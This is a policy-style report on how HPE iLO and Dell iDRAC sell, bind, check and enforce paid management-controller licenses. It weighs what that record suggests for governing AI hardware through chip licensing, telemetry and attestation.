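# Paid feature licenses on HPE iLO and Dell iDRAC as a precedent for governing AI hardware

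## Server management controllers and how a license key unlocks a feature

Server makers sell some functions of their machines separately. The delivered hardware and firmware can already perform these functions, but the customer must buy a license, called a feature license in this report, to switch them on. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Dell do this with the management controller, a small separate computer on the server's board that monitors and controls the server even when the main processor is off. HPE's is Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), and Dell's is the integrated Dell Remote Access Controller (iDRAC). The practice is relevant to governing artificial intelligence because some proposals would make AI chips depend on an operating license, a renewable permission without which a chip stops or slows down. Feature licenses provide a record of what happens when a vendor keeps control over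 part of a machine that the customer owns and houses.

### What the controller does

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) describes baseboard management controllers (BMCs), the generic name for devices such as iLO and iDRAC, as parts of a computer's hardware that run separately from its operating system and allow remote control even after a shutdown. *Lights Out*, a security conference talk (Moore, 2026), describes the controller as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, flash storage, operating system and user accounts. It runs on auxiliary power, so it starts when someone plugs the server in, before any of the server's own firmware runs, and stops only when the mains power is cut. In recent iLO generations, according to HPE, the processor is an 800 MHz ARM core, which is slow compared with the chips it manages. The controller usually has its own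 network port, though on many servers it can share one with the host.

Suppose a server in a distant data center fails to start. An administrator logs in to its controller over the management network and checks the record of temperatures, fans, memory and power supplies. Through the remote console, she can see the server's screen and type on it. She can also boot the server from a disc image on her laptop (vendors call this virtual media), install new firmware, and press a virtual power button. HPE and Dell include power control, health monitoring and firmware updates in the price of the server. They charge extra mostly for convenience features, especially the full graphical console and virtual media.

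The server's workload, such as databases, websites or AI training, runs separately from the controller, on the main processors and accelerators under the host's operating system. HPE advertises that its monitoring software sits in the iLO firmware, which leaves the host's memory and processor free for applications. The workload therefore keeps running when the controller loses a paid feature. HPE and Dell use licenses on the controller to withhold a console, but the controller's position would allow far more. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls its firmware "highly privileged", since whoever commands it can turn the server off or change what it boots.

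### The life of a license

Dell once sold the upgrade as a physical part, and customers had to shut down and open the server to install it. *Managing Dell EMC PowerEdge Server Software Licenses by using Digital Licensing* (Matthews and Swapna M, 2017) explains that, from Dell's 12th server generation on, a file provides the upgrade while the server keeps running.

If a customer orders the upgrade with the server, the factory applies the license. If the customer buys it later, the vendor first records how many licenses the customer has paid for. This record is called an entitlement. Dell emails the customer the order number, an entitlement ID and a link to an online portal. One entitlement can cover any number of servers, but according to Dell Technologies' *OpenManage Portfolio Software Licensing Guide* (2023), the customer must exchange it for individual licenses, each for one machine. HPE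 likewise sends one certificate per order, however many licenses the order contains.

The vendor then issues the license. A Dell customer enters a server's service tag, Dell's serial number, in the portal, which generates a license file bound to that tag. The portal does not release unbound files. HPE issues a license key, which is a string of characters. HP's *Adding an ilo advanced license key*, written before HPE became a separate company, tells the administrator to log in to the controller, type the key into a box and accept the license agreement. A Dell administrator uploads the file through the controller's web page or a command line, and for large fleets a Dell tool can bind and install up to 1,000 licenses at a time.

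In general, the controller's firmware must then check that the vendor issued the license, that the license fits the device and product, and that it has not expired. The license record displayed on a Dell controller shows the entitlement ID, the service tag to which Dell bound the license, the license type and the expiry date. If the check succeeds, the firmware switches the device to the paid tier, and the new functions appear in its menus and commands. A few need a restart, according to a Dell manual, and deleting the license returns the controller to its base functions.

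HPE's paid licenses are perpetual. The "1yr" or "3yr" in their product names refers to support and updates, and the features keep working after that term ends. Trial licenses do expire, after 30 days at Dell and 90 days at HPE, and the server then reverts to the tier its owner has paid for. Vendors might hesitate to use expiry more widely because it could lock customers out of their data. Dell offers no trial of Secure Enterprise Key Manager, which handles the encryption keys for a server's drives, and warns that if a trial license expired with no full version installed, the data on the drive would be locked.

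Under HPE's terms, a license lasts for the life of the server it is installed on and cannot move to another. Dell lets customers transfer a license. The customer unassigns it in the portal, assigns it to the new server's service tag, and downloads a new license file. Dell relies on the customer to remove the old file from the old server. Its management tool shows a compliance warning if it finds the same perpetual license on two systems, but this helps only if the customer runs the tool and acts on the warning. For refunds, Dell relies on the customer's declaration that it has removed or destroyed all copies.

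Licenses cause the most trouble during repairs. The controller sits on the server's main board, so a failed board takes the installed license with it, and the replacement has no service tag until someone enters one. Normally the tag and the license are restored from a backup. *The license binding ID does not match the device unique identifier*, a thread on Dell's support forum (Bernard, 2024), describes a case where they were not. Bernard's company had fitted what he believed was a used board, and the controller rejected the license with the message in the thread's title. The administrator who had set up the server had left, nobody could find a backup of the license file, and the company's Dell account did not list the machine. His team entered the original tag on the new board, Dell's staff sent a new file, and the features came back three days after his first message, although he had held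 a valid license throughout. The effect was worse on an older generation. Dell's *idrac7 virksomhet lisens nytte for bruk etter hovedkort utskifting*, a support page with a Norwegian title, notes that the controller's dedicated network port stays off after a board replacement until someone reinstalls the license. Dell supplied a 30-day trial license as a stopgap, which an administrator had to install on the affected server itself.

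### Choices in the design

Vendors can build the check in several ways, and the cases in this report differ mainly in how they combined them. The first choice is how the device recognizes a genuine license. Write $m$ for the content of the license, for instance "this server, this tier, this expiry date". With a shared secret, the vendor and every device hold the same value $K$. The vendor computes a short code from both,

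$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(m),$$

where MAC stands for message authentication code, and issues $m$ and $t$ together. The device recomputes $t$ with its own copy of $K$ and compares. The trouble is that the value that checks a license also creates one. Anyone who extracts $K$ from a single device can issue licenses for every device that holds it.

A digital signature lets a device check a license without being able to create one. The vendor signs the license content $m$ with a private key $sk$, producing $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m)$. The device stores only the matching public key $pk$ and tests whether $\mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(m,\sigma)$ succeeds. An attacker who reads $pk$ out of the firmware cannot use it to produce a new $\sigma$. However, signatures are longer than typical license keys. A 25-character key drawn from 32 symbols carries 125 bits, while a common modern signature (Ed25519) takes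 512 bits, or 103 such characters, not counting the license content. Few administrators would type that, which is one practical reason to deliver a signed license as a file.

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many devices share it. Moore compared ways of protecting stored account passwords, not licenses, but the same reasoning applies. One vendor had compiled a single encryption key into its firmware, so anyone who extracted the key could decrypt the stored passwords on every installed unit. Another gave each unit its own key in a secure chip, so a successful attack exposed the passwords on only one board.

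Device binding makes a license valid only on one identified device, to stop people copying genuine licenses to other machines. Without it, a leaked key works on any machine of the right type, however good the cryptography. HPE sells some licenses in which one activation key covers many servers, while Dell ties each license file to one service tag. Matthews and Swapna M say Dell's binding helps with auditing and accounting, and do not mention piracy. Binding is only as secure as the identifier it uses. Bernard's team needed to write the original service tag onto a second-hand board and was able to, so the tag is a less secure basis for binding than a secret key that the manufacturer fixes in the chip.

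A device can check its license offline or against the vendor's server. Offline checks suit management networks, which careful operators cut off from the internet, but the vendor then cannot withdraw a license it has already issued. Dell's portal, for example, can record that a license has moved while the old server continues to use it. Online checks let the vendor count and revoke licenses, but any outage at the vendor then affects its customers. With short-lived licenses that need regular renewal, the device can work offline for a while, and the vendor's refusal to renew takes effect when the current license expires. These licenses need a clock that the owner cannot set back. Dell counts trial time while the system has power, which avoids relying on the calendar but pauses the trial when the server is switched off.

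Finally, a vendor decides which rules the device enforces and which it leaves to the contract. A Dell controller requires the license file to match the server's service tag, but Dell relies on the customer's promise to delete the old copy after a transfer, backed by audits and the commercial relationship. That may be enough for a large company that buys servers from Dell every year. It would do little to restrain a buyer who had no such relationship or who had obtained the hardware in breach of the rules.

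### The firmware under the check

However strong the license cryptography is, the firmware still has to check whether the license is valid before enabling the feature. Someone who can run altered firmware on the controller can remove that check without forging a license. *PMFault* (2023), a paper on attacks through management interfaces, found that the controller firmware of one server board was neither encrypted nor signed. On such a board, a signed license file would add little protection against a determined owner.

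The remedy is a root of trust, a hardware component that performs the first firmware check, on which all later checks rely. HPE states that it builds the data for validating iLO's firmware into the chip, where nobody can alter it along the supply chain. At power-on the chip verifies the first piece of firmware before running it, that piece verifies the next, and so on up to the code that reads the license. Dell includes a silicon root of trust and signed firmware updates in its lowest tier at no extra charge. Both companies present the mechanism as protection for the customer against intruders. A license lock uses the same mechanism to restrict the customer, which changes the threat model (who might attack, and with what access, resources and motive). The attacker may now be the owner, who has administrator rights, physical possession of the board and no deadline. The owner's motive is modest,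 since Dell's 2023 price list put the Enterprise upgrade at $489 per server.

A signature shows where firmware came from, but not whether it is still safe to run. If version 5 has a flaw that lets a user skip the license check and version 6 fixes it, version 5 still has a valid signature, so an owner who can reinstall it gets the flaw back. Rollback protection prevents this, usually with a hardware counter that only goes up and a rule that the device refuses firmware below the counter. But operators can have legitimate reasons to downgrade, and HPE's controller stores firmware packages that administrators can use to go back from a faulty release. A vendor who wants to allow such downgrades while blocking unsafe ones has to advance the counter only for releases that fix a security hole, and explain to customers why some downgrades work and others fail.

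An outside party also cannot rely on a device's own report of its state. Moore describes iLOBleed, malicious code that investigators found on HPE controllers in 2021. When an administrator installed new firmware, the code simulated the upgrade and remained in place. Attestation addresses this problem. In its usual form, described in *SEDAT* (2021), a trusted verifier obtains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software running on a remote device and compares it with the expected value, and the hardware root of trust authenticates the measurement. A vendor could then refuse to renew a license for any device that does not prove it runs approved firmware. The weakness of attestation is that it may not cover every component. The cloud system in *A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust* (2019) uses attestation to reject servers with compromised firmware before a customer receives them,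 but the paper lists management controllers, and the firmware of some graphics processors, among the parts that may need other measures.

### Three questions for each case

The same three questions apply to each of the following cases. Did the lock work technically, refusing the feature without a valid license and granting it with one? Did people get around it by forging keys, sharing genuine ones or altering the firmware? Did customers accept it, or did they complain, buy elsewhere or force the vendor to back down?

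The answers to these questions can differ. A weak check can last for years if the feature is cheap and the buyers are companies with auditors, and a sound one can fail because customers refuse to pay for something they believe they already own. The second question is the hardest to settle from public evidence, since people who bypass a license seldom announce it. A lock without known bypasses may be strong, or the feature it protects may never have been worth the effort of bypassing it.

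## HPE iLO: one paid tier and keys that cover many servers

HPE includes iLO Standard with every server at no extra cost and sells a license, iLO Advanced, that switches on the rest of iLO's functions. It used to sell several other licenses but had withdrawn them by April 2019, so iLO Advanced is now the only paid option.

### What Advanced adds

In the iLO specification that HPE updated in December 2025, the free tier monitors processors, memory, fans, drives and power supplies and keeps event logs. It also provides a virtual power button, which can restart a frozen machine, and a text console, which works in every state of the server and shows the text that the operating system writes to its serial port. An administrator without a license can also see the server's screen remotely while the machine starts up. According to the family data sheet that HPE revised in April 2019, most servers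 need an Advanced license for the remote screen to work after the operating system loads.

ServeTheHome's *HPE iLO 6 Essentials to Advanced Upgrade What Changes in the UI* is a hands-on test of the rest of the paid tier. The site, which reviews server hardware, compared the menus of a small HPE server before and after installing an Advanced license. It calls the server's starting tier Essentials, the name of a license HPE had withdrawn years before, but the comparison still shows which functions stay off until the owner pays.

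| Function | Without a license | With iLO Advanced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health monitoring and event logs | Yes | Yes | HPE |
| Virtual power button | Yes | Yes | HPE |
| Text console over the serial port | Yes | Yes | HPE |
| Remote screen, keyboard and mouse | Until the operating system loads (always on blades) | Yes | HPE |
| Virtual media | Only on blades | Yes | HPE |
| Login through a company directory | No | Yes | ServeTheHome |
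| Smart-card login | No | Yes | ServeTheHome |
| CNSA mode (stricter cryptography) | No | Yes | ServeTheHome |
| Copying logs to another machine | No | Yes | ServeTheHome |
| One-button secure erase | No | Yes | ServeTheHome |

Paying does not guarantee every function on the list. A banner on ServeTheHome's machine advertised power capping, which limits how much electricity a server draws. The function did not appear after the upgrade because that model did not support it.

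Blades, the thin servers that slide into a shared chassis, are the exception in the table. A feature table that HP published for iLO 2, several generations ago, already listed the remote console and virtual media as free on blades. A ServeTheHome reader, describing the same exception at Dell, pointed out that a blade has no other way to connect a console. Whatever HPE's reason, the exception shows that the charge is a pricing decision, because HPE's controllers provide the same function without a license on blades and require a license for it on other servers.

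### Security functions in the paid tier

Half of the table's rows concern security. Directory login is probably the most important of them for a large operator. It lets the controller look up each user in the company's central account system, such as Microsoft's Active Directory. Otherwise, every controller keeps its own list of users and passwords, so when an employee leaves a company with 500 servers, someone has to delete the account in 500 places or write a script to do it. The free tier does include individual accounts with separate rights, a record of logins, and growing delays after failed attempts.

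CNSA mode restricts the controller to the algorithms that the NSA prescribes for national security systems. Copying logs to another machine keeps an intruder who controls the server from erasing the only record of the break-in. HPE says Advanced also adds ways to detect intrusions and restore firmware after an attack.

HPE may also charge for control over firmware downgrades. *iLO License service*, HPE's guide for programmers, reproduces a controller's license record, which lists directory login, firmware scanning and a "downgrade policy" as active functions. The last entry appears to mean that rollback protection on these servers is partly an option that the owner buys and configures. If so, it would do little to protect a license check, because the owner could leave it off.

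### From several licenses to one

HPE used to sell more than one paid tier of iLO. For the servers it sold in the mid-2010s, it offered Essentials for small and midsized businesses, Advanced, Scale-Out, and an Advanced license for blades. By July 2017 it had added a tier above them all, the Advanced Premium Security Edition.

With version 1.40 of the iLO 5 firmware, HPE discontinued all of these except Advanced, saying that it was simplifying its licensing. Its replacement list directs buyers of both Essentials and the Premium Security Edition to Advanced. Customers at the top of the range benefited, because functions that had required the Premium edition now came with Advanced, according to Comfeel's *HPE iLO Advanced 1-server License with 1yr Support on iLO Licensed Features*, a Czech reseller's product page that carries HPE's text. Small businesses lost their dedicated license and had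 to choose between the free tier and Advanced.

The reseller Corporate Armor lists Advanced at $399 with one year of support and $469 with three, and sells each for about 5 percent less. The functions never expire, so the extra $70 buys only two more years of support and updates.

For a time, an individual key activated only the paid functions in the firmware present when the customer installed it. HP's *ProLiant Essentials Integrated Lights-Out Advanced Pack*, a specification of April 2009, applies this limit to keys bought from July 9, 2007. Customers needed a paid upgrade key for functions that HP added in later versions, but fixes remained free. This arrangement is hard to run because the controller has to keep track of which functions were present when the customer installed the key.

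HPE's free iLO trial lasted 60 days in 2009 and now lasts 90. The sample record in HPE's programming guide also shows a limited test license that works until a set calendar date. The firmware can enforce an end date, so HPE sells perpetual licenses by choice. It is unconfirmed whether HPE also gave away keys in 2020, when the pandemic kept many administrators out of their data centers. The change log of its iLO specification has no entry between December 2019 and June 2021, and HPE's trial page mentions only the 90 days.

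### One license per server, one key for many

HPE's basic rule is one license for each server, with no transfers. The key has 25 characters in five groups, and a script can send it to the controller in a single network request. A controller holds one license at a time, so a new key overwrites the old one. A separate request deletes the installed key.

This procedure doesn't stop a customer from deleting the key on a server she is retiring and entering it on the replacement, but HPE's terms forbid it. In *ILO2 from G5 on a G7* (2011), a thread on HP's support forum, a customer replacing more than 100 licensed servers with 49 newer ones asked whether the old licenses could be transferred, having noticed that the agreement ruled it out. At today's list price, 49 new licenses would cost $19,551.

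A reply to Jeremy (2011), in *iLO Advance* on the same forum, explained that customers can buy licenses in three ways. Customers can buy them singly, each with its own key. They can order a set quantity and receive one key for all of them, which HP calls a flexible-quantity license. Or they can sign a contract, the Activation Key Agreement (AKA), and use one key over a period of time.

Under an Activation Key Agreement (AKA), HPE assigns a single master key to a company, department or branch, according to HPE's *Volume Licensing Program (AKA Program) Request Form*. The customer activates licenses as needed and commits to at least 100 per product over the term. HP's *Activation Key Agreement*, from the 2009 specification, gives the term as one to three years and notes that purchases under the agreement involve no delivery. The customer already has the key, so the order only records the purchase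 for accounting.

HP's 2012 license terms, the *Additional License Authorizations*, require anyone using a master key to submit a purchase order for the number of licenses activated, either before or at the time of activation. A vendor normally releases goods after payment, but the holder of a master key can activate licenses without the vendor and is responsible for reporting how many.

Customers noticed early on that the controllers did not limit how many servers could share a key. In *Activation Key ilo Adv. Pack*, Remco (2004) wrote on HP's forum that he had activated three boards with one key and asked whether this would affect their functions. Someone replied that each board needed its own license and that HP sold a license for multiple units, but mentioned no technical obstacle. Later that year, a customer with a few thousand servers asked in *Proliant DL Ilo advanced licensing* (2004)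 whether one key would work for all of them, reasoning that it might because the controllers did not communicate with each other. One answer was that reusing a key broke the license agreement unless the key came with a volume license.

In *iLO Advanced Pack Licence Key Distribution EnMass*, Simon (2007) had a separate key for each of about 100 servers and asked whether he could enter one key on all of them and keep the rest to show in an audit. The reply recommended a master key or a script that reads the keys from a file, but did not answer his question about audits. These are informal posts, and only Remco reported a test, on early hardware. However, nobody who replied suggested that the device would reject a key that had already been used.

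### A buyer with 500 servers

Suppose a company wants Advanced on 500 HPE servers. Individual licenses at the $399 list price cost $199,500 in total and come with 500 different keys. If administrators save time by entering one of those keys on all 500 machines, HPE has received full payment, but the company has broken the agreement as the 2004 thread describes it. If the company instead buys one license for $399 and enters its key on all 500 machines, each controller still holds a genuine key, as in the first case.

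Under an AKA, the company receives a master key. Write $P$ for the number of licenses it has ordered and $N$ for the number of servers on which it has entered the key. The contract requires

$$N \le P.$$

Each controller checks only that the key is valid for its type of server. It cannot check whether more servers use the key than the customer bought licenses for, because it has no record of HPE's orders and no count of the other servers using the key. The sample license record has a field for the number of seats, so a key may carry its own limit. Even then, a controller would need a count of the seats already used by other servers.

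If the company orders the minimum of 100 licenses and activates all 500 servers, then $P = 100$, $N = 500$, and it has not paid for 400 licenses. 4Networks' *HPE 512487-B21*, a British reseller's page for the AKA license, lists a recommended price of £310 per license, so the shortfall is £124,000 at that price.

HPE could discover this only by comparing its own records with the company's. Its sales records show 100 licenses. They may also show 500 servers, but that wouldn't prove the other 400 were activated, since many customers are content with the free tier. The iLO 5 manual describes a page that lists the license status of every server in a group, so an auditor with access to the company's network could count the activated servers quickly. Without an audit, HPE depends on the company to report honestly.

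Several things encourage the company to do so. It has signed a contract, it probably buys more servers from HPE, and the people who place its orders are often not the people who enter its keys. HPE's support for the paid functions also comes with a registered purchase, and a customer who loses a key needs proof of purchase to get another. This is probably enough for most large companies. Perhaps only HPE could estimate how many of them activate more licenses than they order.

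None of these incentives affects someone outside the relationship, such as the buyer of a second-hand server, and working keys circulate publicly. Controllers check keys offline, so HPE cannot withdraw one. It could block a known key in a later firmware version, but only on servers whose owners install that version. If the key came from a volume agreement, the block would also stop it working for the customer that paid for it.

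This kind of check is therefore little use for counting AI chips. A government that licensed 100 chips and wanted to know whether 500 were running would have the same problem as HPE, but the buyer might not cooperate with an inspection of its books.

### Do newer controllers bind a key to one server?

Unofficial sites disagree on whether iLO 5 and later controllers tie a key to a single machine, but HPE's own documents show that volume keys are not tied to one server's serial number. The current specification offers flexible-quantity and AKA licenses, each with one activation key for many licenses. HPE's iLO 5 manual explains how to install one key on a group of servers in a single operation, provided the license covers that many servers.

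Single-license keys also seem not to be tied to a particular server, though the evidence is less complete. HPE never asks for the server's serial number in its instructions for buying and registering a license, and according to HPE, the request that installs a license contains only the key. ServeTheHome bought its key on eBay and used it on its own machine, so HPE is very unlikely to have tied the key to that machine when issuing it.

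HPE's manual and specification describe no check that would detect a second use of a single-server key, though it remains unsettled whether any recent firmware does so. The license record in HPE's programming guide includes a chip identifier and the server's serial number, which could suggest that keys are tied to individual servers. However, the record lists iLO itself as its signer, so the controller most likely added these identifiers when it produced the record. HPE does not state that a controller compares them with anything in the key. The only restriction of this sort in the iLO 5 manual is that a key for one type of server cannot license another type.

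A key of 25 characters is also too short to hold a signature of ordinary strength, let alone a serial number as well. HPE does not publish how its controllers verify keys. They could use a shared secret or an unusually short signature, and either would be easier to attack than a signed file like Dell's.

### Customers' reactions and the 2014 firmware dispute

Complaints about the license have been mild and persistent. In *iLO licensing* (2010), someone passed on a customer's objection that Dell had no such charge. More than a decade later, a reader of ServeTheHome's article compared the license to paying extra for power windows in a Mercedes. Another reader had just bought the upgrade for 74 small servers, although he was unsure whether he needed more than the remote screen and virtual media. These commenters are not a representative sample of HPE's customers. HPE has kept a paid tier for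 over two decades, so enough buyers evidently accept it.

HP met much stronger opposition when it began to charge for firmware updates that had been free. In February 2014, HP vice president Mary McCoy announced that from February 19 only customers with a warranty, a support agreement or a Care Pack, HP's prepaid support package, would get firmware updates for ProLiant servers. *HP Clarifies New Firmware Policy for ProLiant Users* (Burt, 2014) reported that anyone with a ProLiant server could download them before then. Owners of older machines faced a real cost, since a Care Pack was several hundred dollars for low-end servers and thousands for mid-range ones, according to iTnews' *HP to charge for server firmware updates, service packs* (2014).

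HP enforced the new rule when customers downloaded files. HP told customers in a notice that a user's account on its support site had to show active coverage for the specific product. Unlike the license keys, this check let HP refuse a request, because each one came to HP's own server under a named account. HP lost that control once the customer had the file.

McCoy defended the change as a way to protect valuable intellectual property and as industry practice. Customers disputed both claims. One, who said their company spent up to $250,000 a year on HP support, called the policy a money grab and planned to replace its HP servers. Another wrote that the policy was already affecting a small shop. Alphr's *HP ends free updates for out-of-warranty servers* cited network consultant Lindsay Hill, who denied that the practice was standard. Dell let anyone download firmware, and Cisco required only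 a login. HP did have one precedent, since IBM had begun that January to check whether customers were entitled to firmware.

On February 12 McCoy published a second post, and HP stated that security and safety patches would stay free for all server customers but kept the rest of the policy. The free patches also protect people other than the server's owner, because attackers can use an unpatched server to attack others. One ServeTheHome reader wrote that he had left HPE because he needed a current support contract to get security updates, which would conflict with HP's 2014 promise. A single anonymous comment is not enough to tell whether HPE's practice changed or the reader misunderstood it.

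The dispute is weak evidence about sales, since customers who threaten to leave do not always do so, but it does show what provoked them. HP had charged for the remote console for years without a comparable reaction. The dispute began when it applied a new condition to machines customers already owned, and to updates they regarded as part of keeping those machines safe. A government that required licenses for AI chips already in use would be making a similar change.

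### What iLO 7 adds

HPE's newest controller, iLO 7, ships in most of its twelfth-generation servers. Its main new security component is a secure enclave, a separate system inside the iLO chip that HPE describes as physically tamper-resistant. The enclave holds the server's secrets, and only iLO's firmware can reach them, through a small set of private commands. This should make it harder for an attacker who finds a flaw elsewhere in the controller's software to read the secrets. HPE designed the enclave to meet the Level 3 hardware requirements of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, but had not obtained the certification as of December 2025.

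Earlier iLO controllers already accepted only firmware signed by HPE. For iLO 7, HPE supports updates signed with LMS, a method that relies only on hash functions, so a future quantum computer that broke today's usual signatures should not be able to forge LMS signatures. LMS signing covers the controller's firmware, the server's startup firmware (the BIOS) and some of the programmable logic on the board. HPE also added a defense against chip clips, which an attacker with the server open can clamp onto a memory chip to read or rewrite its firmware.

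These measures would make a license check much harder to remove. They also obstruct owners who want to replace HPE's firmware with open-source software such as OpenBMC, unless HPE signs or permits it. HPE does not connect the enclave or the new signatures to licensing. It lists them as standard iLO features and still sells Advanced separately, with the same activation keys as before.

HPE now has most of the parts it would need to bind a license to one machine. Besides the enclave, customers can order a server with a factory-installed identity that nobody can change afterward, meant to prove the machine's identity when it joins a company network. HPE could issue licenses that work only with that identity, but it would have to give up the master keys that its large customers find convenient and replace the license whenever it replaced a failed board.

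## Dell iDRAC: license files tied to one server

Dell ties each iDRAC license file to one server's service tag, so a customer who orders 500 licenses gets 500 files. HPE would have to do the same to bind its licenses to individual servers. Dell's method closes the gap left by HPE's volume keys, but it creates new problems, mostly when a server needs repair.

### Four tiers, then three

iDRAC9, the controller in Dell's 14th, 15th and 16th server generations, comes in four tiers: Basic, Express, Enterprise and Datacenter. Each tier includes everything in the tiers below it. Dell ships its smaller models with Basic and its larger ones with Express. The 17th generation has iDRAC10, for which Dell cut the tiers to three and named the free one Core. The table shows the main additions at each tier, with the list prices that Dell Technologies published in March 2026.

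| Tier | Main additions | Price with a new server | Price if bought later |
|---|---|---|---|
| iDRAC9 Basic | Health monitoring, power control, text console, firmware updates | Free | |
| iDRAC9 Express | Email alerts, power and temperature graphs, GPU inventory | Free on larger models, $423 on smaller ones | $549 (14th generation) |
| iDRAC9 Enterprise | Remote screen, virtual media, directory login, power capping | $831 | $1,039 |
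| iDRAC9 Datacenter | Telemetry streaming, scans of the startup firmware for malicious code, finer control of cooling | $1,171 | $1,464 |
| iDRAC10 Core | Monitoring, alerts, firmware updates, secure erase | Free | |
| iDRAC10 Enterprise | Remote screen, virtual media, two-factor login, central logging | $1,394 | $1,433 |
| iDRAC10 Datacenter | Telemetry streaming, GPU telemetry, leak detection for liquid cooling | $1,785 | $1,911 |

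ITPro's *Dell iDRAC10 review* describes the three tiers as a welcome simplification, but they also cost more. An iDRAC10 Enterprise license bought with the server includes two products that Dell otherwise sells separately: the key manager for encrypted drives ($249) and Secured Component Verification ($99), a certificate that Dell signs in the factory and that lists the identifiers of the server's components. A small firm that only wants the remote screen has to pay for both. Without them the license would cost $1,046, which is still $215 more than the iDRAC9 version.

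Dell has also raised its prices for functions that are already in customers' firmware. In October 2023 the iDRAC9 Enterprise upgrade cost $489 on Dell Technologies' list, whether the customer bought it with the server or years later. The guide's revision log records a price change in August 2025, and by March 2026 the same upgrade cost $1,039 for a server already in use, more than twice as much. Large buyers usually negotiate discounts, so not everyone pays this increase. Still, a vendor with a feature lock can change its terms after the customer has bought the hardware, and buyers of AI chips with a similar lock would have reason to worry about this too.

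### Telemetry as a paid feature

The Datacenter tier is the most relevant to oversight because it includes telemetry streaming, in which the controller continuously sends measurements to a computer the owner chooses. Dell says these include performance, health, power and temperature. Without streaming, a monitoring program has to request readings from each controller, which is hard to do across a large data center. Dell's *Transform Datacenter Analytics with iDRAC9 Telemetry Streaming* suggests that owners also use the data to notice unusual logins or physical tampering with a server.

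An outside overseer who wanted to know how a data center uses its machines would ask for much of the GPU data that iDRAC collects. Weeks of steady, high power draw across thousands of GPUs, for instance, would suggest a large training run. On iDRAC10, GPU telemetry and sensor readings from separate GPU cards require the Datacenter license. iDRAC9 lists and monitors GPUs from the Express tier up, but Dell's cloud monitoring service, AIOps, shows GPU metrics only for servers with a Datacenter license.

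The telemetry data an overseer might want is a paid feature, though the firmware on a cheaper tier already contains the feature. Dell's *Server Configuration Profiles* notes that an administrator without the license can see most of the telemetry settings in the configuration template but cannot turn them on.

The price is a minor obstacle for AI servers. Dell makes Datacenter the default tier on its XE models, which include its eight-GPU servers, and $1,785 is a tiny share of what such a machine costs. The expense can be substantial across many ordinary servers. A rule requiring telemetry from 1,000 16th-generation servers already running on a free tier would cost their owner $1.46 million at list prices.

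An overseer would find it harder to trust this data than to pay for it. Dell designed telemetry for owners who monitor their own machines, so the owner switches it on, picks the measurements and decides who receives them. An overseer receiving the data could not tell whether the owner had left out some servers, and would need attestation from each machine and an independent count of the machines. The telemetry also measures a server's activity, not its location, so it would not replace the location reporting that some laws would require of AI chips.

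### From purchase to import

An administrator who wants the remote screen on a 15th-generation server bought without it can order the Enterprise license for $1,039. Dell then emails her a link to the online account where it keeps customers' licenses. Dell long called this the Digital Locker and moved it into My Account, its general customer account, in early 2026. She has to sign in with the email address her company gave when ordering. If nobody remembers the address, Dell's customer service can change it once she supplies the order number. If the company bought through a reseller, she may first have to register the product with a code.

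The customer finds her order in her account, asks to download the key, and types the server's service tag into a form. Dell's *LIC008*, a support article from December 2025, warns customers to use capital letters and check for mistakes, because submitting the form binds the license to whatever tag they entered. A customer who binds a license to the wrong server has to ask Dell's technical support to reassign it.

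The license arrives as an XML text file in a compressed package. The administrator uploads it to the controller, then logs out and back in to use the Enterprise functions. The controller checks the file offline, so she could bring it to the server on a USB stick.

Dell's *Import an iDRAC license using USB drive using Lifecycle Controller* lists the conditions for importing a license file. The file must be undamaged and unexpired, and the server must not already have it. A perpetual license must not be tied to another server's service tag. An administrator can import a leased license only after its lease has begun, so the controller can enforce a start date as well as an end date. A server can hold up to 16 licenses, whereas an HPE controller holds one.

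HPE relies on its volume customers not to activate more licenses than they have ordered. Dell's controllers enforce that limit, because each file works on only one service tag. The limit can still fail if a customer moves a license and leaves the old file in place, or if two boards carry the same tag.

Binding also gives Dell a register of which license belongs to which server, and HPE has nothing comparable for its volume keys. The register records what Dell issued and to whom, but not whether the server is running, which country it is in or who owns it now.

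### When the file and the server do not match

If the administrator uploads the wrong file, the controller rejects it with the error LIC008, which Bernard also received after his board replacement. Dell gives three possible causes: the customer bound the license to another server's tag, the customer has not yet bound it to any tag, or the license is for a different generation of server.

Dell ties each license to a server generation as well as to a single machine. Servers of the 14th and 16th generations both run iDRAC9, with the same tiers at the same prices, but a license for one will not import on the other. Dell has a procedure for transferring licenses between servers, but states that customers cannot transfer them across generations. The service tag already limits each license to one machine, so the generation rule adds little protection against copying. It mainly affects customers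 who replace old servers with newer generations, since they have to buy their licenses again. A company that replaces 100 servers from the 14th generation with 100 from the 16th would pay $83,100 at list prices for the Enterprise tier it already had.

### Lost files, repairs and resale

A customer who loses a license file can usually download it again from My Account. For motherboard replacements, Dell's *How to Import and Export an iDRAC License Using the Web Interface* (revised March 2026) tells customers to export the license beforehand and import it afterward. Exporting takes a few clicks, but the controller must still be working, and customers usually replace a motherboard because it has failed.

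Dell has since reduced this risk. According to Matthews and Swapna M, owners of iDRAC7 servers had to back up the license themselves, while iDRAC8 automatically stores a copy and restores it after a board replacement. According to Dell, a feature called Easy Restore keeps the service tag, license and system settings on a separate flash device so that the new board can recover them. Dell still asks owners of iDRAC9 servers to export the license first, presumably because the automatic copy sometimes fails.

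If it does fail, the administrator has to type the service tag into the new board's setup menu. Dell allows this only while the field is empty, and nobody can change the tag afterward, so a typing error means replacing the board again. The rule helps keep licenses tied to one server, because otherwise an owner could make one server pass for another by retyping its tag. It also makes used spare boards a poor choice, since they normally carry the tag of the server they came from. Bernard's team entered the original tag on a board that he believed was used, so either someone had cleared the field or the rule has exceptions.

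The buyer of a complete used server gets the paid tier with the machine, because the license stays on the controller and the service tag stays on the board. If the board later fails and no one has backed up the license, replacing it can be hard, because the record of it is in the first buyer's account. In 2021 Dell's support staff told the owner of a second-hand server that they could not resend his license without details of the original purchase, which he doubted he could find. He might then have had to buy the license again.

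### A rack license that expires

Apart from trials, the iDRAC tiers are perpetual. Dell recently introduced a subscription, the Integrated Rack license, that customers install through the same license manager. It is for OpenManage Enterprise, Dell's console for managing many servers at once. Dell sells it for one or three years, only for its integrated rack systems. It adds functions for managing a rack as a unit, such as measuring spare power capacity, switching machines on and off in sequence, and responding to leaks in the liquid cooling.

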